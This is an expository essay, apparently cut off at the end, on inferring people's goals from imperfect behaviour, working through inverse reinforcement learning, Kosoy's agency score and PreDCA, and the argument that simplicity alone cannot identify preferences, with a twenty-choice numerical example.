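# People as partially competent optimizers: inferring goals from imperfect behaviour

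## The problem of learning goals from imperfect behaviour

Goal inference means working out what someone wants from what they do. People do it constantly, and they can do it even when the person they are watching fails. For example, a chess player who loses a game might bring out her pieces, defend her king, think for ten minutes about a difficult exchange, and then leave a rook where her opponent can take it for nothing. Nobody watching would conclude that she wanted to give the rook away, because her moves as a whole make sense as an attempt to win in which losing the rook was a blunder.

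Most formal models of goal inference assume that people choose the best means to their ends, or very nearly the best. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) points out that such models cannot explain someone losing a game of chess. In the paper's experiment, eighteen adults watched animations of a figure in a maze trying to reach one of three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors, with keys that worked only once. In one animation, the figure used a key on the first door on the way to the red gem without collecting the other keys it needed, so it could no longer reach the gem. The viewers picked the red gem as the goal as soon as that door opened, although they knew the figure would never get there. A standard model, which allows only for random wrong steps, instead lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the yellow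 gem, because the figure could still reach the yellow one without any keys.

One proposal for closing this gap treats a person as a partially competent optimizer, meaning an agent whose whole pattern of behaviour scores well, though not perfectly, on some goal. It does not explain where the imperfections come from.

### Policies, utility functions and expected utility

A policy specifies what a person would do in every situation she might meet. The chess player's policy includes the moves she made in one game and the reply she would have given to every other move her opponent could have tried. A "situation" can include everything that has happened so far, so even a person who learns from experience has a single policy, which covers how her behaviour changes as she learns.

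No observer ever sees a person's whole policy, but theorists often assume they have it, to test whether enough data would remove the difficulty. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano imagines having unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations. The task is only to find a reasonable approximation to what that human wants, and he thinks even this version of the problem is wide open.

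A utility function is a rule that gives each possible course of events a number for how good it is. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) use the example of chess, with a utility of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The player can only choose a policy, and the result depends partly on her opponent. So we compare policies by expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by how likely each outcome is. A policy that wins 50% of its games, draws 30% and loses 20% has an expected utility of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. A policy is optimal for a utility function when no other policy has a higher expected utility.

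Researchers in machine learning usually work with rewards, which are numbers attached to single steps. They value a whole course of events by adding up its rewards as r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …, where β is between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. This sum is a utility function, so the difference between rewards and utilities matters little here.

Reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, starts from behaviour and looks for a reward or utility function that would explain it. This is useful for tasks such as cleaning a table properly, which many people can demonstrate while a machine records them, but for which nobody knows how to write down the reward. Economists had already been doing much the same thing under another name to predict how people would respond to changes such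 as a new tax on cars. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

The main reason to infer people's goals instead of just copying their behaviour, as Rohin Shah explains in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), is that imitation at best matches human performance. A system that had learned what people care about could pursue it more capably than they do.

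### Twenty choices, two of them wrong

Suppose a person faces twenty yes-or-no choices, all equally important to her. By her own standards she gets eighteen right and two wrong, meaning that with a clear head she would want to change those two answers. Her policy is the list of twenty answers, and her utility function counts how many are right. An observer sees the answers but not which two she would want to change. The example leaves out nearly everything about real life, but it is simple enough that we can count every policy she might have had. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576.

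Now let the observer assume that she is perfectly rational. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, describe this as the typical assumption in the field. The observer then has to find a utility function on which no other list of answers beats hers. Her real utility function drops out at once, because changing either of the two wrong answers would raise her total. What remains are functions that count her mistakes as correct, or that at best do not care about them. (The second kind includes a function that gives every outcome the same number. It fits any behaviour whatever, which is one reason why a perfect fit proves so little.)

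An assistant that pursues the inferred goal has the same problem. Let U(π) be the expected utility of a policy π under that goal. Because the observer chose U so that U(π) is never higher than U(her policy), the assistant can search all million lists without finding an improvement. It will return either her own twenty answers, including the mistakes, or another list with the same expected utility.

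An assistant with more information than the chess player, or more ways of acting, could still serve the inferred goal better than she does. But this would not help her much, because the inferred goal includes her mistakes. If the assistant assumed that she played perfectly, it would conclude that she wanted to lose the rook, and it might help her lose it sooner.

Assuming that people are rational does less harm in narrow domains. Christiano accepts that people can behave roughly rationally when they drive from one point to another, which fits the success with Google Maps, but he doubts that the same approach will work for designing a city or running a company. Outside narrow domains, people quite often act against what they say they want. *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018), an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, gives the example of people who say in a relaxed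 moment that they want healthy food but later act otherwise.

An observer also cannot discard a decision just because it looks foolish. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a doctor's decision can look poor because the records lack something the doctor saw at the time.

### Three ways of allowing for mistakes

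Filan (2020), introducing an interview with Shah, noted that people do not act optimally and that we cannot program in exactly how they fall short because we do not know that either. Researchers have responded by adding random noise, writing down specific biases, or requiring only that the policy score well.

In a noise model, usually the Boltzmann model, a person picks better options more often than worse ones but makes random errors. In the twenty-choice example, each answer has a small chance of being wrong, so two wrong answers in twenty are unsurprising. Noise models handle such stray errors well. In the animations where the figure took a few false steps and then corrected itself, Alanqary and colleagues found that models with only random action errors matched the human viewers slightly better than their own more elaborate model did. The noise models did much worse when the figure had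 a bad plan, because a bad plan produces a run of steps that all go wrong for the same reason. Many economists instead assume that the person chooses optimally, and that her choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything she sees. This assumption helps with the doctor example but not with the rook example, which involved a real mistake.

The second response is to specify how people go wrong. One might assume, for instance, that a person discounts hyperbolically, so that immediate rewards pull on her far more strongly than her long-run plans would justify, and then infer her goals with that bias taken into account. Alanqary and colleagues modelled several limitations together. Their simulated agent may briefly confuse its goal with a similar one (it spells "paer" when it means "pear"), plans only a few steps ahead, and sometimes takes an action it did not intend. Across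 all sixteen maze animations, the inferences drawn with a version of this model correlated at 0.87 with those of the human viewers. So a good account of specific errors can work very well. But the account may be wrong, and Shah argues in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* that humans are complicated enough for any such model to be wrong somewhere. Shah has also tried learning the biases from the data along with the goals, but he points out that behaviour alone cannot separate the two without further assumptions.

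An observer can also require only that the person's policy score well on a candidate goal. Her twenty answers are evidence for her real utility function because they do far better on it than most lists of twenty answers would. The two wrong answers weaken the evidence without ruling the goal out. In Vanessa Kosoy's version, the observer ranks the person's policy among the policies that person might have had. The closest method in mainstream machine learning is that of Kim and colleagues, who keep every reward function on which a demonstrator falls short of the best possible result by no more than a stated amount. With several demonstrators, they keep only the functions that pass for all of them, so more data can shrink the set but never enlarge it. Their method needs someone to specify in advance how far from optimal each demonstrator may be. A ranking does not need that figure, because the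 observer works out how well the person did on a given goal as part of the inference.

### Leaving out the cause of the errors

This kind of scoring does not model why errors happen, whether from randomness, bias, tiredness or inattention. Two policies with the same expected utility on a goal are equally strong evidence for that goal, whatever caused their errors.

Christiano calls the error model "the main affair" of inverse reinforcement learning, since it specifies which parts of a person's behaviour an assistant should keep and which it should discard. But the observer can use the goal to identify what to correct, without knowing beforehand what sort of mistakes to look for. Once the observer has settled on a utility function, the mistakes are the choices where a different action would have scored higher. In the twenty-choice example, exactly two choices meet that description.

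Christiano doubts that describing how humans depart from the rational pursuit of their goals is any easier than describing human behaviour in full. If he is right, a method that doesn't need this description avoids most of the work. It also avoids the risk of relying on a wrong theory of error. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) illustrates this risk with a simulated driver that had limited attention. The researchers tried to account for its behaviour without modelling attention, by adding an extra reward to the true one and adjusting the amount of random error and the discounting of the future. They found a scenario where no such combination was good enough. A method that has to reproduce every action fails in that scenario, but there is no need to reproduce the actions if the method only tests whether the driving was good by the standard of some goal.

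The result now depends entirely on how the method chooses the goal, however. Many utility functions, some of them absurd, will give a person's policy a high score, so the method needs a reason to prefer the sensible ones. Consistent mistakes are also harder to handle than occasional random ones, because a regular mistake can look much like a preference.

### Where the idea comes from

Kosoy's proposal is part of a research programme that she sets out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). The programme aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, starting from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Because real agents are not ideal, one of the programme's central problems is to determine which systems are agents, how competent they are and what goals they have, without assuming a particular utility function at the outset.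 Kosoy lists learning human values "by regarding humans as agents" among the uses of such a theory. Whether people have utility functions is disputed, but she argues that it is reasonable to start by assuming they do.

Kosoy calls the hoped-for result superimitation. A superimitator would receive another agent's policy and produce behaviour that pursues the same goals significantly better. She contrasts this with most work on inverse reinforcement learning, which she thinks usually aims to match the original behaviour or to improve on it only by reducing noise.

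None of this is a working system. Google Maps uses inverse reinforcement learning on real trips, whereas Kosoy's measure is only a definition, and it depends on quantities that no computer can calculate exactly. It also takes the person's complete policy as given. She describes the alignment protocol that would use it as "currently informal" and says that most of the work remains to be done. The work seems to be continuing, since *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, her page of brief notes, lists a call for applications to her mentorship from January 2026.

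## Ranking a person's policy among the alternatives

The observer turns Kosoy's ranking into a number by counting the policies the person might have had that would serve a given goal at least as well as her actual policy.

### Scoring a policy on one goal

The observer first fixes a goal U and calculates the expected utility of the person's policy under it. The observer also needs a reference distribution, a probability distribution over the policies the person might have had. The observer then finds f, the share of this distribution that does at least as well on U as the person's policy. The person's agency score for U is −log₂ f bits, so each halving of f adds one bit.

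In the twenty-choice example, the simplest reference distribution makes all 1,048,576 lists of answers equally likely, as if someone had tossed a coin for each choice. The perfect list, the 20 lists with one error and the 190 with two all do at least as well as a list with two errors, so f is 211/1,048,576 and the score is about 12.3 bits. Someone tossing coins would do this well about once in 5,000 attempts.

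| Errors | Lists that do at least as well | Share f | Agency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.00000095 | 20 bits |
| 1 | 21 | 0.00002 | 15.6 bits |
| 2 | 211 | 0.0002 | 12.3 bits |
| 5 | 21,700 | 0.021 | 5.6 bits |
| 10 | 616,666 | 0.59 | 0.8 bits |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 | 0 bits |

The score falls gradually as the errors add up. A goal that gives every outcome the same value fits any behaviour perfectly, but it scores zero here because every policy ties with hers, so f is 1.

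A policy picked at random from the reference distribution has at most a 2^(−k) probability of scoring k bits or more on a given goal. To see why, take the worst policy that scores at least k bits. All the policies that score at least k bits do at least as well as this one, so their combined share is no more than its f, which is at most 2^(−k). This guarantee only covers a goal that the observer named before seeing the behaviour. Someone who tries enough goals afterwards will find one that fits by luck, which is one reason to penalize complicated goals.

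### From optimization power to PreDCA

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) used the same idea before Kosoy did, but ranked outcomes instead of policies. To measure "optimization power", we find the share of possible world states that the agent would like at least as much as the actual one, then take the base-2 logarithm of that share's reciprocal. Yudkowsky used a logarithm because the shares are often tiny. For example, it would take far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as one of Shakespeare's by shuffling the letters of a book.

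Yudkowsky added that we could rate plans in the same way, by how improbably high their expected utility is compared with that of all possible plans. A policy is a complete plan, so this is already essentially the agency score. He also noted that an observer often has to infer the preferences first. Some of the evidence is then used up in working out what the mind wants and how powerful it is, so the theory that there is a mind is only worthwhile if it predicts more than these inferences use up.

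In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel gave a formal version for policies. They were developing a theory of agents that treat themselves as part of the physical world, and wanted to compare agents with different source code. Their definition requires a baseline distribution over policies, a prior over hypotheses about the world, and a loss function (a utility function with the sign reversed). An agent's "physicalist intelligence" is minus the logarithm of the probability that a random policy from the baseline has a loss no greater than the agent's own. This is the agency score with a more elaborate treatment of the physical world.

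That definition takes the loss function as an input, so it measures how good an agent is at a task we already know. Kosoy's 2022 proposal PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) uses the measure in the other direction. It describes an assistant that identifies its user and then infers her goal from hypotheses about her behaviour.

### Weighing one goal against another

PreDCA gives each candidate goal U a probability proportional to

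2^(−K(U)) / f,

where K(U) is the goal's description length and f is the share of reference policies that do at least as well on it as the person. Because 1/f is 2 to the power of the agency score, the whole expression is 2 to the power of the agency score minus K(U). In other words, it is 2 to the power of the net score. A goal with one more bit of net score is twice as probable.

Suppose there are only two candidate goals for the person with twenty choices. Under the first, which is her real goal, she made two errors. Under the second, she made none, but this goal takes ten more bits to describe. The better fit multiplies the second goal's weight by 211, because 211 possible lists of choices do at least as well as hers under the first goal and only one does under the second. The ten extra bits divide that weight by 1,024. Her real goal is therefore about 4.9 times as probable as the other,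 with a probability of 83 per cent. If the second goal had taken only seven extra bits to describe, it would have been the more probable one.

An observer can also use net scores to decide how far something is an agent at all. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* compares three definitions. One takes the highest net score that any goal achieves. Another averages 1/f over all goals, counting simple ones more heavily, and then takes the logarithm, which amounts to adding up PreDCA's weights. The definition that Kosoy slightly prefers replaces the agency score with the length of the shortest program for any policy that does at least as well as the observed one. (All three search over the agent's possible beliefs as well as its goals, and they penalize complicated beliefs too.)

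Kosoy interprets her preferred score as roughly "how many of the bits needed to describe" a policy contribute to its agency. For any computable policy, the score can exceed the policy's description length by at most a constant. She can also show that there are policies with arbitrarily high scores that come close to this limit, but she has not been able to show this for the other two definitions. She leaves open whether all three definitions agree up to a constant.

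### A person who draws from the best policies

PreDCA's rule looks like Bayes' rule, in which the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The factor 2^(−K(U)) can serve as the prior, but it is less clear why 1/f should serve as the likelihood. The share f is the probability of doing at least this well by chance, whereas the likelihood is the probability that a person with this goal would behave exactly as she did.

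A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* raised a similar objection, comparing the measure to p-values. Suppose we know that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome of 10 bits is then evidence that no optimizer was at work, even though chance would produce an outcome at least that good only once in 1,024 attempts. The commenter guessed that the measure would work if an optimizer were equally likely to achieve any number of bits.

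This guess leads to a simple model of the person, from which we can derive a rule very close to PreDCA's. (The derivation is a reconstruction, and Kosoy may have had other reasons for the rule.) Suppose a person with goal U draws her policy at random from the best fraction q of the reference distribution, ranked by U. If q is 1, she acts entirely at random. If q is 1/1,000, her policy is in the best thousandth.

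Limiting the draw to the best fraction q makes each policy in that fraction 1/q times as likely as in the reference distribution, and makes all the others impossible. Her actual policy is in that fraction if f is at or below q. So if we knew q, every goal that meets this condition would get the same factor of 1/q, and every other goal would get zero. This would be much like the method of Kim and colleagues, in which someone has to specify in advance how far each demonstrator may fall short.

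But we do not know q, so we average over it. Let each halving of q be equally likely, so that q is as likely to lie between 1/4 and 1/2 as between 1/2 and 1. This is a log-uniform prior, and its density is proportional to 1/q. (We also need some smallest value of q, below any f that we expect to meet, or the probabilities would not add up to a finite number.) Only values of q between f and 1 contribute, so the factor for the goal is proportional to

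∫ (1/q) · (1/q) dq, taken from f to 1, which equals 1/f − 1.

For the list with two errors, 1/f is about 4,970, so subtracting 1 makes no practical difference. For a list with ten errors, subtracting 1 reduces the factor from 1.7 to 0.7. The model therefore agrees with PreDCA's rule whenever the person does much better than chance. The derivation also assumes that no two policies tie. If the draw breaks ties at random in the twenty-choice example, the factor for two errors is multiplied by about 2.6, which adds 1.4 bits.

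The prior on q matters much more than this. If q were equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the same calculation would give the natural logarithm of 1/f. The factor for a goal on which she made no errors would then be only 1.6 times the factor for a goal on which she made two, instead of 211 times, and the weights would depend almost entirely on description length. This uniform prior describes people poorly because it gives even odds that q is above one half, which would make them barely competent. The log-uniform prior seems better, but it oddly makes a person as likely to be between 39 and 40 bits competent as between 0 and 1. Someone who knew how competent people usually are at the things they care about could improve on both priors, and the weights would then no longer follow 1/f.

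Jessica Taylor proposed a design for AI systems, called a "quantilizer", that draws at random from the best fraction of a distribution. She proposed it because such a system is less likely to do something extreme than one that always picks the best option. Here, the same procedure describes a person whose policy is good but otherwise random. The description is crude, because nobody chooses a whole policy by drawing lots and because it implies that a person's errors depend only on the reference distribution and the cut-off. We can use PreDCA's rule without believing this model, but the model gives us one set of assumptions under which the rule is correct.

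### Ranks and the size of losses

The agency score depends only on the order in which a goal ranks the policies. Multiplying all the utilities by ten or adding a constant to them doesn't change the score, which is convenient because it doesn't change what the person wants either. But large changes in the stakes can also leave the score unchanged.

Suppose the perfect list of twenty answers wins a prize worth 1,000, and any other list is still worth the number of answers it gets right. The person with two errors now gets 18 out of a possible 1,000. Her agency score is still 12.3 bits, because the same 211 lists do at least as well as hers. This seems wrong as a measure of how well she did, but it is more reasonable for inferring what she wanted, since someone who tried for the prize and just missed would produce a list like hers.

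A near miss earns no credit in the ranking if it earns none under the goal. If only the perfect list were worth anything, her list would tie with all the other failures and score 0 bits. The figure that wasted its key in the maze would also score 0 bits if we considered only that maze, because it never reaches the red gem. But a policy covers many mazes, and a figure that reached the red gem in most of them would still rank high.

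We might want a measure in bits that also accounts for the size of gains and losses. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews several proposals and tries to adapt Yudkowsky's measure in this way. It finds that adding a terrible outcome with no chance of happening can make the result arbitrarily low.

They then wrote down six conditions for a measure that compares what an agent achieved with what would have happened by default. Small changes in the inputs should make only small changes in the result. Multiplying the utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them should not change the result. The measure should be zero when expected utility has not changed, and it should rise whenever expected utility rises. The result for a gamble should be the average of the results for its outcomes. They proved that any measure meeting all six conditions is equivalent to the gain in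 expected utility over the default, in some choice of units, so a new measure would have to give up at least one condition.

Yudkowsky's original measure fails three of the conditions, including the requirement that the score rise with expected utility. In one example, a bad outcome worth 0 happens half the time by default, the best outcome, worth 10.01, happens about once in a million times, and a good outcome worth 10 happens the rest of the time. An agent that always gets the good outcome scores 1 bit. An agent with an even chance of the best outcome and the bad one scores 10 bits on average, although its expected utility is only about half as high.

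Kosoy's version avoids this fault because it ranks policies by their expected utility before taking the logarithm, so a policy with higher expected utility never gets a lower agency score. But the score breaks other conditions on the list. Ten errors out of twenty is what coin tosses would give on average, but it scores 0.8 bits instead of zero. The score of a gamble is also not the average of its outcomes' scores. If a person gives the perfect list half the time and a list with ten errors otherwise, she gets fifteen right on average and scores 5.6 bits, while the average of the two separate scores is 10.4 bits.

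Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that gives up only the condition about gambles. It is the size of the smallest change to the default distribution that would make it do at least as well on average as the agent did. (Size here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far one distribution departs from another.) For the twenty choices, with coin tosses as the default, the measure gives 20 bits for no errors, 10.6 bits for two errors and exactly zero for ten. It can never exceed the agency score, because restricting the default to policies that do at least as well as the agent's is one such change, and its size is −log₂ f.

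Garrabrant's measure is sensitive to the stakes. When the perfect list wins the prize of 1,000, the person with two errors gets only about 0.1 bits, because a slightly higher chance of the perfect list would bring the average up to 18. That score reasonably reflects how much she achieved, but it would discard nearly all the evidence that she was trying to win. It is also unclear whether a measure of optimization should always rise with expected utility. A robber who isn't caught may have needed more skill than someone with a menial job, even if the job pays better.

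### What to compare the person with

Everything so far depends on the reference distribution. Making every policy equally likely works well enough for the twenty choices, where we assumed that the right answers follow no pattern. In other cases, it gives too much credit for mere regularity. Yudkowsky points out that if a coin always comes up heads, we gain nothing by supposing that it wants to. But if all sequences of 1,000 tosses are equally likely, the coin scores 1,000 bits on the goal of getting heads, and that goal has a very short description.

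Kosoy and Appel suggest using a simplicity prior as the baseline, which makes policies with shorter programs more likely. The probability of a policy is then roughly 2 to the power of minus its description length in bits. A program that always outputs heads might take 20 bits, so a coin that always lands heads could not score more than about 20 bits, however many times it was flipped. Similarly, a person cannot score more on any goal than the number of bits it takes to describe her policy.

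Comparing a person with other people might seem more natural. Yudkowsky thinks we do this when we judge whether a solution is impressive, because we take a basic level of intelligence for granted and give credit only for what would have required some effort from us. If ordinary people got each of the twenty choices right 80 per cent of the time, about a fifth of them would make two errors or fewer, and the person's score would fall from 12.3 bits to 2.3.

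Comparing a person's policy with other people's would be a mistake when inferring goals, because the more widely people shared a goal, the harder it would be to detect. Nearly everyone tries to avoid being hit by a car, for example, and nearly everyone is good at it. A person of average care would rank in the middle and score about 1 bit, so the observer would have almost no evidence for one of that person's strongest goals.

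The observer's own expectations are unsuitable for a similar reason. If a friend is driving me to the airport, I may have no idea which way she will turn at the next junction, but I am confident that we will arrive. A distribution that matched my beliefs would therefore contain mostly routes that reach the airport, and my friend would get little credit for finding one. To measure her competence, I have to compare her with an imaginary driver who turns at random. It is easy to see what to remove from my beliefs in this case, but it is generally hard to say what would remain of an observer's beliefs about someone without any assumption that she is trying to do something.

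A simplicity prior avoids this difficulty because it does not refer to people, but it gives too much probability to policies that a short program can find by searching. A program that calculates the expected utility of every policy under U and follows the best one is short because it needs only a description of U, a description of the world and a few instructions for searching. The best policy for U is therefore never much more complicated than U, and the simplicity prior gives it a probability of at least about 2^(−K(U)), reduced by a constant factor for the rest of the program. This means the agency score for U can exceed K(U) by at most a constant, so the net score can never be large, no matter how competent the person is.

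Kosoy ran into this problem in an early version of her measure and described two ways around it. One is to judge policies against a prior that mixes every computable environment. No computer can calculate this prior exactly, so the short program that searches for the best policy does not exist. The other is to penalize programs for the time and memory they use as well as for their length. An exhaustive search through a million lists then incurs a substantial penalty, and a person who finds a good list without searching exhaustively can get a high score. The second approach is closer to what we usually mean by competence, since a chess player is good mostly because she finds strong moves in a few minutes.

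The 2023 version of the measure takes the first approach. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suspects that this approach does not remove the problem entirely, because explicit optimization algorithms are so short that some programs that are very clearly agents would still get a low score. The commenter argues for this but does not prove it.

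## Why complicated goals must be penalised

Whatever a person does, her behaviour is perfect for some goal. One example is the copying goal, a utility function that is highest for behaving exactly as she did and lower for anything else. For the person with twenty choices, it counts how many answers match the twenty she gave. Only her own list matches perfectly, so her agency score on this goal is 20 bits, the highest possible, compared with 12.3 bits on her real goal. If the observer chose goals by agency score alone, none could beat the copying goal, and an assistant that pursued it would reproduce both of her mistakes.

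The copying goal looks contrived because writing it down means listing all twenty answers. PreDCA penalizes it by subtracting the goal's description length. But there is a well-known argument that an observer cannot use a preference for short descriptions to work out what people want.

### An argument that simplicity is not enough

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), divide a person into a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, so it contains all her good sense, biases and errors. They assume the observer knows the person's complete policy and exactly how her environment works, so further observation would add nothing. The observer must then work out which planner and reward function produced the policy.

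Too many pairs of planner and reward could have produced the policy. A rational planner produces it if its reward is the copying goal. An anti-rational planner, which always picks the action with the lowest reward, produces it if the sign of that reward is reversed. An indifferent planner ignores the reward and produces the policy regardless, so behaviour alone does not rule out any reward function. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that whatever the assistant does, its regret could be at least half the worst possible regret.

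We can usually avoid results like this by assuming that simpler hypotheses are more likely, but Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this doesn't work here. We can start with the shortest program that describes a pair producing the person's policy. We then add instructions that run its planner on its reward to get the policy, and wrap the policy in one of the contrived pairs. These instructions are short in any reasonable programming language, so the contrived pairs are never much longer than the shortest pair.

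If we take the true reward and planner and put a minus sign in front of the reward and another inside the planner, the behaviour stays the same and the description grows by only a few bits. Someone who wants to be healthy and manages it fairly well is therefore about as simple to describe as someone who wants to be ill and plans so badly that she mostly stays healthy.

They also conjecture that the true pair is more complicated than the contrived ones. An accurate account of human bias would contain many numbers. For example, irrelevant figures such as the last digits of a social security number can change how much people will pay for something, and the account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and the same person may judge her own values differently depending on the order of the questions. Choosing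 one account over the others therefore takes information that is not in the behaviour.

This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. One critic objected that if a person's brain contains something like goals and a flawed way of pursuing them, the shortest program for her policy might be one that describes this true pair. The true pair would then tie with the contrived ones. That would not help the observer much, because the reversed pair would still be about as short.

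Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions can't come from observation. They think people must already share such assumptions, because we often agree about what someone else wants and where she is going wrong.

### Scoring the contrived goals

An observer who ranks policies assumes that the person does well on her goal compared with the reference distribution, rather than searching over planners. This assumption excludes anti-rational and indifferent planners from the start.

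Suppose each of the twenty choices is between two brands of the same product, and the person wants the cheaper one. The cheaper brand is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, so the list of correct answers has no pattern, but the goal can be stated in a few words. The table below compares five candidate goals, with coin tosses as the reference distribution. The description lengths are illustrative.

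| Goal | Errors by this standard | Agency score | Description length | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the cheaper brand | 2 | 12.3 bits | 5 bits | 7.3 bits |
| Buy the cheaper brand, with two listed exceptions | 0 | 20 bits | 15 bits | 5 bits |
| Give exactly the answers she gave | 0 | 20 bits | 22 bits | −2 bits |
| Anything will do | 0 | 0 bits | 2 bits | −2 bits |
| Buy the dearer brand | 18 | 0.00003 bits | 5 bits | −5 bits |

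The reversed goal is to buy the more expensive brand. It is as short as the real goal, as Mindermann and Armstrong would expect, but only 21 of the million possible lists do worse on it than hers. The double minus sign no longer works because the observer can reverse the goal but not the requirement that she be good at pursuing it.

The copying goal gains 20 bits, but listing the answers takes 20 bits and the instruction to reward a match takes a couple more. Its score gets worse with more data. With 200 choices, it would gain 200 bits and take slightly more than that to describe. The real goal would still take 5 bits to describe, and someone who made 20 errors in those 200 choices would have an agency score of about 109 bits on it.

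The goal with two exceptions scores much closer to the real goal. There are 190 ways to choose two items out of twenty, so naming her two errors takes 7.6 bits, and turning them into correct answers raises the agency score by 7.7 bits. These almost exactly cancel, and the real goal scores higher only because saying that there are exceptions, and how many, takes a few more bits. More data does not widen this gap much, since naming 20 errors in 200 choices takes 90.4 bits and gains 90.5. If a few words were enough to pick out all her errors, the goal with exceptions could score higher.

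The real goal also has to be simpler than the behaviour. If her goal were a list of twenty arbitrary preferences instead of a rule about price, it would take at least 20 bits to describe. Her net score on it would be below −7, and the copying goal would score higher. Mindermann and Armstrong say that a reward function is usually much more succinct than a policy, although they also cite several authors who think human values are very complex. The method can still work with complex values, provided that people pursue them well enough to score more bits than the values take to describe.

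In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy says that Mindermann and Armstrong argue that inferring a utility function from behaviour alone is essentially impossible, and that she argues the opposite. They disagree less than this suggests, because Mindermann and Armstrong's result applies to an observer who assumes only that the planner is simple, while Kosoy also assumes that people are good at getting what they want. Hers is a normative assumption in Mindermann and Armstrong's sense, since watching someone could never show that they were not anti-rational. If her approach works, one fairly weak assumption of this kind may be enough.

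### Goal-directed intelligence and ADAM

Kosoy proposed her first measure of this sort in 2020 and called it goal-directed intelligence. She started from the fact that every policy is optimal for some goal and some beliefs. If the copying goal isn't available, contrived beliefs will do instead, such as the belief that any departure from the policy leads to disaster. So her measure penalizes both. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is a utility function U and a prior over environments ζ for which every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

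C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g.

C measures complexity, and D penalises unusual beliefs, increasing as ζ departs from a standard prior ζ₀. So g is the amount by which the complexity of the simplest policy as good as the person's exceeds the combined complexity of her goal and beliefs. A person who makes mistakes can still score well if no simple policy does as well as hers. Under the copying goal, only her own policy does as well as hers, so the left side is C(π). C(U) is about the same, so g is about zero.

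Her 2023 measure has the same structure. It is the algorithmic descriptive agency measure, or ADAM, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* defines as

g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ],

where the minimum covers all policies π′ that do at least as well as π. M is a universal Turing machine, which we can think of as a programming language capable of expressing any program. Each language has its own simplicity prior over environments, so choosing M amounts to choosing what the agent believes. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest description of the goal and the language together.

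The variant closest to PreDCA is

g′(π) = max over U and M of [ −log₂ f − K(U, M) ],

where f is the share of a simplicity prior over policies that does at least as well as π. It can exceed g by at most a constant, because f includes the shortest policy that does as well, and the prior gives that policy a probability of about 2 to the power of minus its length.

An ideal agent such as AIXI has an infinite score when no computable policy can match it. A very long policy can still have almost no agency. For example, if someone answered a thousand questions by tossing a coin, her answers would take about a thousand bits to describe, but they would almost certainly not serve any short goal well. Kosoy conjectures that if a program makes random choices, the average score of the policies it produces is no higher than about the length of the program, which would mean that agency rarely arises by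 chance.

### The wrapper objection

A commenter on the 2020 definition pointed out that the goal of copying a policy takes hardly any more code than the policy itself. We can take the policy's program and add a few lines that give a reward as long as the agent has done exactly what that program would do. Every policy is therefore optimal for some reward function that is only slightly more complex than the policy.

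Kosoy replied that a minimal overhead is very large by her standards. The goal is then as complex as the policy, so the score is about zero. A policy counts as intelligent only if it is far more complex than its goal, so the overhead has to be "substantially negative".

The commenter still objected, because a short program can also recover the policy from the copying goal, so the policy can never be much more complex than the goal. Kosoy agreed that this is true of the copying goal and said it is why her measure rejects that goal. Other goals could be much simpler than the policies that serve them.

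Her reply is right about the copying goal, but the commenter's second point is more general than it looks. A short program may also be able to recover a policy from an ordinary goal by searching for the policy that best achieves it.

### When a short program can find the best policy

Short search programs keep net scores low when the reference distribution is a simplicity prior, and they would do the same to Kosoy's measures. Let π* be the best policy for a goal U, given a prior over environments ζ. If a program can calculate the prior and carry out the search, then

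K(π*) ≤ K(U) + K(ζ) + c,

where c is the length of the search instructions. A person can do no better than π*, so after we subtract the description of her goal and beliefs, at most c bits are left, whether she is a beginner or a grandmaster.

This problem wasn't visible in the shopping example because coin tosses generate a policy as a bare list of answers. If a policy can refer to prices, the policy "buy the cheaper brand" is about as short as the goal. With a simplicity prior as the reference distribution, most of the 7.3 bits in the table would disappear.

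Kosoy's first remedy was to charge for computation as well as length. She represents a policy as a machine with a finite number of internal states. At each step, a circuit takes the current state and the latest observation and produces an action and a new state. A program writes the circuit in advance. The complexity C combines five costs:

- the length of the program;
- the size of the circuit, which measures computing time;
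- the memory needed to act, which is either the circuit's depth or the logarithm of the number of states, whichever is greater;
- the time the program takes to write the circuit;
- the memory the program needs while writing it.

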